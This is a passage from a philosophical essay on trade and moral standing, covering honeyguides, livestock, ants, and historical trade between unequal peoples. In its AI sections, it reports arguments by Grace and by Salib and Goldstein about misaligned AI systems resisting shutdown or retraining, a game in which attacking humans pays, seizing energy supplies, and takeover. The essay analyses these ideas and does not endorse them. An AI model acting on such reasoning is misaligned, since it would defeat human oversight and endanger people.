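So the repaired claim may be true, but trade plays no part in making it true. Similarly, "Left-handed people who can feel pain have moral standing" is true even though being left-handed is irrelevant to moral standing.

Someone might base moral standing on agency instead, meaning the capacity to act on one's own aims. The way honeyguides learn calls suggests that they have some agency. But a bird, like the prisoner in solitary confinement, can be an agent without anyone to trade with. People in the Adamaoua region of Cameroon used to follow honeyguides. The ecologist Mazi Sanda told Mongabay that some have stopped, partly because the birds now lead them to hives that belong to somebody else. These birds can still act on their aims, even though the spread of beekeeping has made them less useful to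 people.

Trade may still create extra obligations to a being that already has standing. A Yao hunter who has followed a honeyguide for half a mile seems to owe that bird some wax, though he doesn't owe wax to every bird in the forest. Reciprocity can explain this debt, but he can owe it to the bird for its own sake only if the bird matters in the first place. The baker has no similar debt to her yeast because yeast doesn't matter in this way.

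### The claim that livestock struck a bargain

People give farm animals food and protection, and take meat, milk, wool and labour. In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), the science writer Stephen Budiansky argued that people didn't simply impose this arrangement. On his account, the ancestors of domestic animals were opportunists that did better near human camps and crops than elsewhere. The tamer ones stayed and bred, and over many generations they and the humans came to depend on each other. The arrangement seems to have benefited the animals, since there are now more than a billion sheep, while the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627.

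The history is more convincing for some animals than for others. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder distinguishes animals such as dogs and cats, which probably came to human settlements for food, from sheep and goats, which people hunted before they herded them. She puts donkeys and horses in a third group, which people seem to have set out to domesticate. A wolf that scavenges at the edge of a camp has approached people of its own accord, unlike a wild sheep that hunters drive into a pen.

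Even where the history is right, it doesn't show that farm animals benefit. A species can become more numerous while life gets worse for each of its members. The existence of billions of other hens doesn't compensate a hen in a crowded shed. Judged by numbers alone, wheat would be among the species that benefited most from farming. The honeyguide's case is different because the bird that leads the hunter to the nest eats the wax itself.

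A defender could set aside the species and say that each animal benefits. A cow gets hay in winter, a vet when she is ill and some protection from wolves, and on a good farm these benefits may be large. But they are benefits to a cow that already exists. According to an older argument, her existence is also a benefit, and she owes it to people who eat beef.

### The pig's interest in bacon

The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen wrote that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon. If everyone stopped eating pork, farmers would stop breeding pigs, and there would be hardly any left. Pigs therefore benefit from the demand for pork, even though they are killed to meet it, provided their lives are good on the whole.

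Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, used the phrase "the logic of the larder" for the argument that we do farm animals a favour by breeding them. In a 1914 essay with that title, he replied that the argument confuses two comparisons. A pig that is already alive can be better or worse off than it might have been, but before the farmer bred it, there was no pig to benefit. Salt concluded that we can't demand gratitude from an animal for bringing it into the world, or use its existence to drive a bargain with it.

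Salt's reply isn't quite decisive. Suppose a farmer knowingly breeds a calf that will have a painful disease from birth. Most people would say that he has done something bad to the calf, even though it didn't exist when he made the decision. If creating an animal can be bad for it, perhaps it can also be good for it. Peter Singer rejected Stephen's argument in the first edition of *Animal Liberation* on grounds like Salt's, but this difficulty later made him less sure.

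Salt has a stronger case if the argument is meant to be about trade. We can say what the honeyguide gained from the hunter because it would otherwise have eaten insects that day. We can't make the same comparison for the pig, which would not have existed without the farmer. Its existence therefore can't be one side of an exchange, whether or not it is a good thing.

The argument fails for another reason even if existence is a benefit. Parents give their children life, but this doesn't entitle them to kill a child at ten, however happy those ten years have been, even if they had the child only because they planned to kill her. A defender of eating bacon can answer that killing a child is worse than killing a pig, perhaps because the child loses more. That may be so, but this answer relies on comparing the pig's loss with the child's, not on the fact that we gave the pig life.

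Stephen's argument also requires the pig to have a life worth living, so it does not support farms where pigs do little but suffer.

### Consent, exit and the terms

The philosopher Clare Palmer criticised the idea of a bargain with livestock in *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract* (1997). Social contract theories usually imagine free and roughly equal parties who understand the terms and accept them because they expect to gain. Palmer argued that domestication doesn't meet these conditions. The animals couldn't understand or consent to any terms, and even if their ancestors had somehow agreed, today's animals did not, and they can't withdraw. Humans set the terms and can change them without asking, so calling the relationship a contract may make domination look like cooperation.

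Lack of consent can't be the whole problem with farming animals, because the honeyguide hasn't consented either and few people think that honey-hunting wrongs it. The greater difference is that the honeyguide can leave the exchange, whereas a dairy cow is kept behind a fence. Wax only supplements the bird's diet of insects, and no hunter can make it guide. allAfrica's *Mozambique* stresses that people have neither domesticated the birds nor deliberately trained them.

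A farmer could reply that the fence also keeps out dogs and thieves, and that parents put a gate at the top of the stairs without oppressing anyone. This is a reasonable defence of fences, but not of the contract, because parents justify a stair gate by saying that it is good for the toddler, not that the toddler agreed to it. A farmer who justifies his fence in the same way has to show that the life inside it is good for the cow.

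The ability to leave affects the terms of an exchange even where neither party has a mind. Discover's *The world’s biggest market (and it’s underground)* contrasts the fungi with rhizobia, bacteria that supply plants with nitrogen. A fungus can connect to several plants and a plant to several fungi, so either can do without a partner that supplies little. Rhizobia stay in one plant's roots. If they supply too little nitrogen, the plant can restrict their oxygen, and they have no way to respond. Livestock are more like the rhizobia, since they can't leave either.

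Suppose a ewe living wild would have a life worth 3 on some scale, and a farmer's hay and shelter raise it to 10. If he then finds a cheaper method that lowers it to 4, she is still better off than she would be in the wild. If she could leave for a neighbour offering 8, the farmer would be under some pressure to treat her better. Since she can't leave, he can choose almost any level between 3 and 10.

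Breeding can also lower the minimum. Many modern sheep grow so much wool that they suffer if nobody shears them. If such a ewe would have a life worth 0 on her own, a farmer who gives her a life worth 1 can truthfully say that she is better off with him. In the model in *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance*, fungi similarly reduce the phosphorus that plants can take from the soil themselves, which keeps the exchange going where it would otherwise collapse. We can't blame a fungus for that, but a breeder who makes animals more dependent can't fairly treat their dependence as a reason to give them less. Gauthier condemns a similar move between people with his rule against bargaining from a position that one has improved by making someone else worse off.

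J. Baird Callicott argued in the 1980s that factory farming breaks an unspoken contract between people and domestic animals. The idea has some appeal, because many farmers feel they owe their animals a decent life in return for what they take. But nobody wrote down the contract's terms, so we have to decide what they are. If we base them on how people used to farm, they permit castration without pain relief, which was normal for thousands of years. If we say the contract must have promised something better, we are relying on what is good for the animals, which we could do without a contract.

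### Gaining from an exchange and still being wronged

There is a serious argument that an exchange can't wrong someone who gains from it. A Hadza man does nothing wrong by staying at home, though the honeyguide then gets nothing from him. If he follows the bird and burns most of the comb, it may still find a few scraps. On this argument, that can't be wrong either, because it leaves the bird slightly better off than if he had stayed at home. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote about exploitation between humans, called the underlying principle the nonworseness claim.

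The principle is less convincing when we apply it to people. Suppose a swimmer is drowning in a storm so dangerous that nobody has a duty to go out to him. A boat owner goes anyway, but refuses to throw the rope until the swimmer promises her his house. He is much better off than if she had stayed in the harbour, but most people think she has taken unfair advantage of him. Once she is beside him and can save him easily, her earlier freedom to stay at home no longer determines what she may demand.

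The honeyguide's case is milder. The bird isn't drowning, the man hasn't trapped it, and he may need the honey to feed his family. He may give the bird too little in return, but it's hard to call this a grave wrong. The farmer has less of an excuse because he has closed off the animal's other options. Someone who shuts a hen in a shed stops her from looking for food or shelter herself, so he can't defend a bad shed by saying that he was free not to buy her.

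These examples are about unfair terms, so someone who doubts that animals can have a claim to fair terms may not accept the conclusion about hens. The objection to cruelty doesn't depend on a theory of fairness. Suppose a man takes in a starving dog, feeds it well and keeps it company for ten years, but burns it with a cigarette once a year because he enjoys the noise it makes. The dog guards his house, so both gain, and over the ten years the dog is far better off than it would have been on the street. He still shouldn't burn it, and feeding it doesn't excuse him.

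## Ants, and the comparison with AI systems

Honeyguides and honey-hunters have learned to answer each other's calls. People have no such signal for ants, and mostly ignore, trap or poison them. This has made ants a stock example in arguments about artificial intelligence. People say "We don't trade with ants" in reply to the suggestion that very capable AI systems might trade with humans rather than kill them.

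The reply seems to assume that ants are too small, weak and stupid to be worth bargaining with, that they have nothing we want, and that if they did, we could just take it. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is broadly wrong. In her view, it treats trade as a swap of existing things, when trade can also create value by matching what one side can do with what the other needs. We could destroy a colony and take its few mouthfuls of food, but to get a clean drainpipe, we would need the ants to clean it.

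Grace thinks ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, check behind a wall for smoke, or carry glue to cracks that people can't reach. They could tunnel under a garden so that people could lay a pipe without digging it up. Farmers have used ants to control pests since about 400 AD.

### The price of a clean cafeteria floor

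Grace estimates what it would cost to hire a colony. One ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms. That much sugar costs about $3. The ants might want more than subsistence to give up foraging, so she guesses a wage of $5 a day.

To estimate how much work a colony can do, Grace starts from meat ants, which take weeks to strip an animal carcass. If they need three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), the colony moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a bread roll, about 50 grams. A colony could therefore clear them for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour in the United States.

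At $35 an hour, $5 pays for less than nine minutes of a person's work, so the ants are cheaper only if a person would take longer than that to sweep the floor. The saving is modest, but Grace says the cafeteria is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people. She may also have set the ants' wage too high. At 2 milligrams per ant, 70 grams of meat would feed only 35,000 ants, so the colony on the bandicoot may be much smaller than a million. Enough sugar for 35,000 ants costs about ten cents a day.

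Ants already collect crumbs without pay. Cafeteria owners still don't want them, partly because nobody can tell the ants to come after closing time, keep off the counters and leave the sugar alone. An owner who hired ants would mainly be paying for their cooperation. This fits Grace's explanation that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. If we could tell a colony that leaving the house at once would earn it a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. She adds that ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a commitment they made five minutes ago.

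This obstacle wouldn't stop AI systems from trading with us, since they can talk to us. Grace doesn't think the two sides would need to share all their concepts. Even a simple message like "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful to both people and ants.

But she concedes that a being that can communicate may still become useless. Ants can do many things that we can't, but AI systems may one day do everything we can, which would make us less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She expects people might keep some niche uses for a while, but doesn't claim they would last. She also accepts that being unable to communicate is one way of being useless, so ants may still be a fair example of how the powerful treat creatures they have no use for.

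### Whether talking would be enough

Some commenters on the essay thought communication mattered less than Grace supposed. One pointed out that people already communicate with many animals, some of which understand exchange, and still don't trade with them. Lassie's trainer may earn millions while giving Lassie only a biscuit, and people can breed more cooperative dogs if one refuses to work.

Another commenter had a dog that ate deer droppings, which can lead to expensive visits to the vet. The owner would gladly have given the dog treats in exchange for stopping, but couldn't explain the offer. This supports Grace only in part, because the owner already controls where the dog sleeps, what he feeds it and whether it has puppies, so he has no need to bargain over those. Better communication would lead to trade only over the few things he can't easily control.

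Some monkeys are better at trading than Lassie. A commenter mentioned the monkeys in Bali that steal tourists' belongings and return them for snacks. The monkeys don't need language for this, because a tourist who wants her sunglasses back understands the exchange well enough. They can also hold out for food, because she can't easily take the sunglasses from a monkey in a tree.

Communication also makes threats possible. Someone who could talk to ants might offer them honey to leave his kitchen, but he might instead tell them to leave or die. One commenter imagined the ants replying that poisoning them would cost him $20 and that they would leave for $1, saving him $19. Another commenter thought he would refuse because he would see the offer as extortion by trespassers, though he could imagine paying ants to leave an empty lot where they had lived for years. So even a simple bargain depends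 on who has a right to the place, as well as on the price.

One commenter repeated a comparison they had seen elsewhere with slave owners, who could talk to the people they enslaved and used this to give them orders. Communication makes it possible for a strong party to trade with a weak one, but the strong party may still prefer force.

Other commenters doubted that language was what the ants lacked. Anyone cleaning a floor has to judge when it is clean and notice if the janitor has moved the bin. On this view, the ants' apparent communication problem is mostly an inability to think and act flexibly enough. Grace had allowed for some of this when she mentioned concepts and memory, so the disagreement may be about what counts as "communication".

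Distrust could also prevent trade. A commenter suggested that if even 1 per cent of humans decided to smash an AI system's robots, the system might not want to hire any humans. For example, if each worker produces 5 units of value a day, but one in a hundred destroys 1,000 units on his first day, the expected damage from a new worker is 10 units. An employer who can't tell the workers apart loses, on average, by hiring anyone who stays for less than two days, and a more cautious employer may not hire anyone.

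The most far-reaching comment listed four conditions for trade with ant colonies: we can communicate with them easily, they keep their bargains, they reliably do some useful work, and we can't build something that does the same work with fewer resources. The commenter thought the last condition would fail between people and a superintelligent AI. In the film *The Matrix*, for example, machines use human beings as a source of electricity. Even if people were paid to pedal generators and did so reliably, the machines would have more efficient ways to make electricity.

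### What we owe to ants that don't trade

Grace asks whether trade would happen. Someone can accept her whole answer and still not know how people may treat ants if it doesn't.

Suppose an engineer invents a device for talking to ants, and a colony agrees to clean her drains in return for sugar. As with the two injured honeyguides, the exchange doesn't determine whether it is wrong to hurt the ants. If ants can suffer, pouring boiling water on the colony for fun was wrong before she invented the device.

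If an ant colony negotiated over sugar, that might be evidence about the ants' minds. It would surprise most biologists and give people reason to take the colony's possible interests more seriously. But the colony would be negotiating, while individual ants would presumably feel any pain. A colony might accept a contract that killed a thousand workers a day if the sugar let it raise two thousand more. If trade gave moral standing, the colony would have it, but the standing of individual ants would remain unsettled.

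When people say "we don't trade with ants" in an argument about AI, they are comparing humans to the ants. They are usually predicting what a powerful system would do to us, not saying that it would be right. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong for such a system to kill people it had no use for can't defend killing ants just by saying that ants are useless to us. There may be other defences, such as that ants probably feel very little.

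### Comparative advantage

Economists argue that a party can find work even when another party does everything better. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour to prepare Alice's tax return and charge her $300. Alice could do it in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She saves $200 by hiring Betty, although Betty is slower.

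Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns, which means that she gives up less than Alice does by preparing one. What someone gives up by doing one thing rather than another is its opportunity cost, and Alice's is high because she is so good at law.

Salib and Goldstein apply this to an imaginary AI system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It can repair its own computers better than people can, but steering repair robots uses computing power that it could use to find primes. It might therefore offer people something in exchange for maintaining the machines, perhaps vaccine formulas that take it little effort to produce. Since there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for its computing power than repairs.

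Salib and Goldstein say that trade between people and an AI system could in theory survive any increase in the system's intelligence, but only if people don't need whatever the system is short of. Specialised AI chips may meet this condition, since nobody needs them to stay alive. Energy is different because people need it to grow food and keep warm. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

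Comparative advantage doesn't make people safe, even where their work has value. It means that both sides do better by trading than by having nothing to do with each other, provided each keeps what it owns. Alice can hire Betty to do her taxes or do them herself, but she can't seize Betty's house and rent it out. A much stronger party may be able to take what the weaker one owns.

Suppose a weaker group's work is worth 5 a day to a stronger party, and the land the group lives on would be worth 20 a day to it. Even if the group worked for nothing, the stronger party would gain 15 a day more by taking the land than by trading. If driving the group out costs 300, the stronger party recovers that in 20 days. After that, it is better off than if it had traded, even though the group still has a comparative advantage.

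Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. If a woman's work is worth 5 a day to an AI system and her food and shelter cost 8, she can find a job and still starve. She could live comfortably if she owned land and rented it out for 20 a day, but then she would depend on the system respecting her ownership rather than on the value of her work.

The comment about *The Matrix* raises a further difficulty. Suppose the AI system could use either a person who accepts 10 a day or a repair robot that needs computing power worth 50 a day. The person is much cheaper, but if a better design reduces the robot's needs to 4 a day, the robot gets the job. Salib and Goldstein are right that greater intelligence raises the value of the computing power the robot uses, but it may also reduce the amount the robot needs, and nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger. Making and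 running more chips also takes energy and land, so a shortage of chips could lead to competition for things people need.

### Contract and property rights for AI systems

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make peace more attractive to both sides. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, plan ahead and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people don't want them to have. They argue that such systems, like companies, should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them.

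Under present law, AI systems have no rights and belong to whoever makes them. A company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. A system that can foresee this has reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once the company switches it off or retrains it. Governments would probably help the company, so the system would have reason to act against people in general.

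Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game in which "attack" includes both shutting a system down and using weapons. The numbers represent how far each side achieves its goals.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI does better by attacking whatever people do. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

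Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts with AI systems, such as computing power in return for a new vaccine, because courts can enforce deals of that size. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. An AI system would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need protection against injury, because an offer from someone who is free to destroy it is more like a threat.

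In their model, each of these exchanges gives each side 3, and an attack by either side ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking, so both sides have a selfish reason to keep the peace.

This assumes trade lasts long enough. If each exchange has more than about a 1 in 1,667 chance of being the last, the expected gain from trading stays below 5,000. The chance could be that high if people might elect a government that cancels the contracts, or if the AI system might soon become strong enough not to need them. Salib and Goldstein say the numbers are only illustrative, and that trade could make both sides far richer over time. If the gains from each exchange grow quickly, the relationship can be much riskier and still be worth keeping.

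Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that their solution leaves two stable outcomes. If each side expects the other to trade, both trade, but if each expects an attack, both attack. The more trade is worth, the less confident a side needs to be that the other will trade. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each, a side should trade only when it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of more than one in six is enough. They think granting rights would help by showing the AI system that people intend to trade.

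Rights would also give the system something to lose. A fine can't deter a system that expects its owner to delete it, but it might deter one that has savings and plans for them. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems could spend their money on weapons or political influence, and suggest making the systems' rights conditional on not doing so. They would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities wholly private.

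Peace on these terms need not be fair. In another of their examples, a war between people and an AI system would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent. But if the AI system had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 72 per cent and people only 8. A settlement that gave people a tenth of all resources and the AI system the rest would then be better for both sides than war.

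The proposal also stops working if an AI system becomes strong enough. Salib and Goldstein concede that a system would have no reason to trade if it could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and gained nothing from their work. They reply that such a system would have to be extremely powerful, since it would also have to stop people from destroying anything it was trying to take. They mention a device that would automatically destroy valuable resources if AI systems took over. That might work, but people would then be protected by the damage they could do rather than by what they could trade.

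A commenter on Grace's essay had already considered whether people could get round this by bargaining while AI systems still need them. In return for help now, a system might promise people a tiny share of the universe later. But people would need to know whether it would keep the promise once it no longer had to, and the commenter suggested that anyone who could check that reliably could perhaps just build a safe system instead. This seems a serious objection to relying on contracts for long-term safety. Salib and Goldstein's small exchanges avoid the problem only while both sides still have something to gain from the next one.

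### Claims based on sentience

Salib and Goldstein make a version of the incentive claim, that trade gives the stronger side a selfish reason to behave well. They say their approach depends only on how AI systems behave, not on whether they are conscious or can suffer.

Other philosophers start with the possibility of suffering. In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, a 2025 paper that Salib and Goldstein cite, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people should give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally. They think some AI systems will meet that standard by 2030. On this view, an AI system could have a moral claim on us even if it had nothing to trade. Goldstein also published an article on AI wellbeing with Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini in 2025, so he evidently takes the question seriously.

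Salib and Goldstein doubt that lawmakers can yet make much use of consciousness or the capacity to suffer in deciding which AI systems to protect. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral standing or whether a being must also be able to feel pleasure or pain. Scientists have several competing theories of consciousness, and lawmakers who choose the wrong one could leave a suffering system without protection. Behaviour is much easier to observe than consciousness. Salib and Goldstein also point to factory farms as evidence that people seldom grant rights out of kindness when those rights would burden them, even to animals that can plainly suffer.

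They argue that protections designed for a system's welfare, such as a right not to be deleted, wouldn't make people much safer. People could still make the system work for them, so long as they treated it a little better. In the version of the game with these protections, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying, which is more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and people get 3,500 from its work. But the result changes if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would then have to give up more than 1,000 to make obeying better for the AI than fighting, and would keep less than 2,999. They would get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, but then the AI would do better by attacking.

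This may be a good reason not to rely on such protections for human safety. But it isn't an objection to the moral claim behind them, because a rule against torturing an AI system would exist for the system's sake. Similarly, laws against beating dogs do little to protect people from dogs, but few people would repeal them for that reason.

The two approaches can support the same laws. Salib and Goldstein think contract and property rights might be good for AI systems that turn out to have welfare, since a system may know better than we do what is good for it. Someone who cares mainly about suffering could favour these rights for that reason.

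The approaches lead to different conclusions when a system can suffer but has little to offer. One AI system might design vaccines and feel nothing, while another is in constant distress and can only do a job that nobody needs any more. People have a selfish reason to honour contracts with the vaccine designer, as they do with a company, but no such reason to relieve the other system's distress. Salib and Goldstein don't claim otherwise, and say that their analysis leaves out moral considerations that may turn out to matter. But whether people want to trade with a system doesn't show whether it has moral standing.

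People could one day be in the distressed system's position, able to suffer but with nothing to sell to far more capable AI systems. Another commenter on Grace's essay doubted that people could stay safe by finding new ways to be useful, since a system that kept them only for their work would eventually replace them. The commenter advised against building a powerful AI system with no concern for human welfare.

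## Peoples who traded: whether commerce protected the weaker side

Peoples have traded with stronger neighbours for thousands of years, and historians have records of how those neighbours behaved. The French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce cures destructive prejudices and goes with gentle manners. The political economist Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, quotes him and then lists peoples who traded a great deal and still became repeated targets of violence, among them Jews in Europe, ethnic Chinese in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa. So trade doesn't always protect a weaker group, and Jha tries to work out when it does.

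### Hindus and Muslims in Indian ports

Jha models a town with two groups, locals and outsiders. They differ only in that outsiders can more easily make a living elsewhere. Each person can stay or leave, make something to exchange, or attack someone and take what they have.

A Hindu weaver who robbed a Muslim weaver would get the man's goods and might also frighten off a competitor. If he drove away the Muslim shipowner who carried his cloth to Arabia, he would be left with cloth he couldn't sell. Economists call the work of the weaver and the shipowner complementary, because each is worth more when the other is available.

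This protection fails if locals can learn to do the outsiders' work, or can seize whatever makes the outsiders useful, such as land or machines. Even a group that nobody can replace may be in danger if it is small and grows rich, because in a bad year its neighbours may prefer seizing its wealth now to having its services later. Jha therefore thinks lasting peace also requires some way of sharing the gains.

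From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslim traders in Indian Ocean ports met all these conditions. The pilgrimage to Mecca had created the world's largest textile market, which non-Muslims couldn't enter. Hindus couldn't steal the traders' contacts along the pilgrimage routes, and building a rival network would have cost far too much. Any Muslim could join the trade, even a recent convert, and competition among Muslim traders gave Hindus better prices.

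Commercial incentives could apparently outweigh a history of violence. In 1026 Mahmud of Ghazni, an Afghan ruler, sacked the Hindu pilgrimage centre of Somnath and killed many of its inhabitants. But in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he could settle in the neighbouring port.

To see whether such tolerance lasted, Jha identified 59 towns that had been overseas trading ports before the eighteenth century, and counted Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 from newspaper reports and official records. About 10 per cent of the old ports had at least one riot, compared with 42 per cent of other towns. After adjusting for differences in geography and history, he estimates the gap at around 25 percentage points. The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, which usually goes with more violence. European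 competition had ended Muslim dominance of the shipping by about 1700, so the need for Muslim ships can't explain why riots were still less likely in the old ports around 1900.

Jha attributes this to customs and organisations that developed in the ports and outlived the trade. In Surat, the Bohras, a Muslim trading community, have paid for clinics that are also open to others, and have helped their neighbours after natural disasters and even riots. Many Bohras sell hardware, glass and other goods that caste Hindus customarily avoided selling. Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away, has a similar share of Muslims, but its Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the patronage of Muslim rulers. More than 324 people died in Ahmadabad during the 2002 riots, while Surat had a reputation as an "oasis of peace".

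Muslim traders may have chosen towns whose people were already tolerant. Jha addresses this by using only the differences between towns that come from their harbours. Medieval ships needed inlets to shelter from the monsoon, and there is no obvious reason why people who live near an inlet should be more tolerant than others. The resulting estimates still point towards fewer riots, but most of those for whether a town had any riot at all are too imprecise to rule out no effect. In the raw figures, six of the 59 ports (10 per cent) had a riot, compared with nine of 53 towns (17 per cent) that had a natural harbour but never became medieval ports. That gap is much smaller than 10 against 42 per cent.

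Two other results from Jha together suggest that something about medieval trade mattered, beyond living by the sea. Thirteen of the medieval ports had silted up by 1901, so ships could no longer reach them, but they show roughly the same reduction in riots as the medieval ports in general. Ports of the colonial period, when Muslims had lost their advantage, were no more peaceful than other towns.

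But the protection weakened over time. Between 1850 and 1950 the old ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns, and between 1950 and 1995 they had about half as many. By 1995 most of them had experienced at least one riot.

### Jewish moneylenders in German cities

In parts of Germany, the Christian majority learned to do the Jewish minority's work. The medieval Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but tolerated Jewish lenders. Guilds also forced Jews out of many other trades, so lending became their main occupation. After the Reformation began in 1517, Protestants could lend more freely. Martin Luther opposed interest in his religious writings but accepted it when advising rulers, and John Calvin defended it in most circumstances. Protestants also promoted schooling, which prepared more Christians for work with contracts and accounts.

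Becker and Pascali (2016), in *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict*, asked whether Jews became less safe where Christians could compete with them. They used histories of Jewish communities and German towns to record whether people in each of 1,298 cities killed or expelled Jews in each century from 1300 to 1700. They compared how this persecution changed in cities whose rulers became Protestant with how it changed in cities whose rulers stayed Catholic. Because they compared changes rather than levels, a city that was unusually violent throughout the period doesn't distort the result.

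In an average century, Jews were killed or expelled in 13 per cent of the cities. These persecutions became rarer over the whole period, but in the sixteenth century they rose in Protestant cities while falling in Catholic ones. Becker and Pascali estimate that the Reformation made persecution 5.2 percentage points more likely in Protestant cities, relative to Catholic ones. They find this shift only in cities where Jews had lent money before the Reformation. Among those cities, in the ones that depended most on trade, the share with a persecution rose from about 30 per cent to about 40 where rulers became Protestant, and fell from about 40 per cent to about 10 where they stayed Catholic.

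Becker and Pascali found a similar pattern in printed books. They collected more than 88,000 from before 1600 and used a computer to estimate how likely each was to be anti-Jewish from the words in its title. After the Reformation, the share of anti-Jewish books in Protestant cities rose by about 0.3 percentage points relative to Catholic cities. This increase was about as large as the average share, which was only about 0.3 per cent.

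Luther's preaching could also explain the rise in persecution, alongside competition, because he called for people to burn synagogues and drive Jews out of the country. Becker and Pascali reply that Calvin was less openly hostile to Jews and more tolerant of lending at interest, yet persecution seems to have increased at least as much under Calvinist rulers as under Lutheran ones. The difference between the two is rarely statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that competition mattered more than preaching, but stronger evidence that Luther's preaching wasn't the only cause.

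The study's main weakness is that Becker and Pascali infer competition from where Jews had been lending before 1500, instead of tracking Christian lenders taking business from Jewish ones, city by city, in the sixteenth century. The records of that earlier lending are incomplete, and they probably cover communities that suffered attacks more fully than others. But Becker and Pascali found that by 1882 Jews had a smaller share of banking in the Protestant parts of Prussia than in the Catholic parts, as one would expect if Protestants had moved into the business.

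Even while Christians needed Jewish lenders, they protected them poorly. Mobs killed Jews in many cities during the Black Death of 1348–50. Jews often paid rulers special taxes for protection, which gave a ruler a reason to allow an occasional attack so that he could charge more. Rulers who expelled Jews often invited them back a few years later. A family that returned knew the ruler wanted its loans and had little reason to expect his help once he could borrow from somebody else.

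### Treaties and battles over American land

American Indians had land, which settlers wanted and could seize. Anderson and McChesney start from the fact that settlers arrived with royal charters granting them land that tribes already controlled. In their model, whether the two sides bargained or fought depended on what they would lose by each, and better weapons reduced the losses from fighting. According to The American Conservative, clear land rights make bargaining easier in this model, especially if other tribes recognise them. A settler who buys a valley from one tribe then has less reason to fear that another tribe will claim it.

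Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The two economists link this reversal to the standing army that the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before that, a settler who tried to seize a tribe's land generally had to risk his own life, perhaps with help from the local militia, so a peaceful deal was appealing. Afterwards, soldiers could do the fighting and distant taxpayers could pay for it.

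The worst of the violence in this case came after half a century of treaties, although Hume expected the boundaries of justice to widen as societies dealt with one another.

The timing fits the explanation about the army, but other things changed in the same decades. Settlers moved west in much larger numbers, they had better guns, and railways carried people and supplies. Better guns also fit the model, but if they explain most of the change, the army matters less than Anderson and McChesney suppose. Counts of treaties and battles can't easily separate the effect of better guns from that of the army.

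The counts also treat every treaty as an alternative to force, including the 1835 Treaty of New Echota, which falls in a period when treaties outnumbered battles. In that treaty, a small group of Cherokees gave up the nation's land in the Southeast, although the Cherokee government rejected it. Three years later the army forced the Cherokees to move west, and thousands of them died.

A threat can also affect a treaty without being carried out. Suppose a tribe would ask 100 for a valley if it could safely refuse to sell. If it expects soldiers to come after a refusal, it may accept 20. In both cases the record shows one treaty and no battle. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) uses game theory to model how colonisers act before a land exchange to undermine the other side's consent. Wood's finding that the government used its military strength to lower the price of land is consistent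 with this. A large number of treaties therefore shows that the government often bought land before 1840, but not that the sellers were free to keep it.

The Acadians, French colonists around the Bay of Fundy in what is now Canada, had exceptionally good relations with the Mi'kmaq for more than a century. The Acadians mostly farmed tidal marshes they had drained themselves, so they had less need of land the Mi'kmaq were using, and they had no large army to fight for them. These good relations did not protect either people from the British, who began deporting most of the Acadians in 1755.

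### Partners and cargo in the Atlantic slave trade

The Atlantic slave trade gave European buyers and African sellers a reason to treat each other well, but the captives were the goods being traded. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, ships took about 12.5 million captives from Africa. European traders rarely captured these people themselves and bought most of them from African rulers and merchants, who were strong enough on the coast to charge fees, bargain over prices and turn buyers away. Tropical diseases also made it dangerous for Europeans to go inland.

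The relationship between European slave buyers and African sellers met many of Jha's conditions for peace. The Europeans supplied cloth, metal and guns, and the Africans supplied captives whom the Europeans could not easily have seized themselves. Each side needed the other to come back next season, so captains gave presents to local rulers and extended credit to merchants they knew. None of this helped the captives, because better relations between the two sides allowed them to trade more people.

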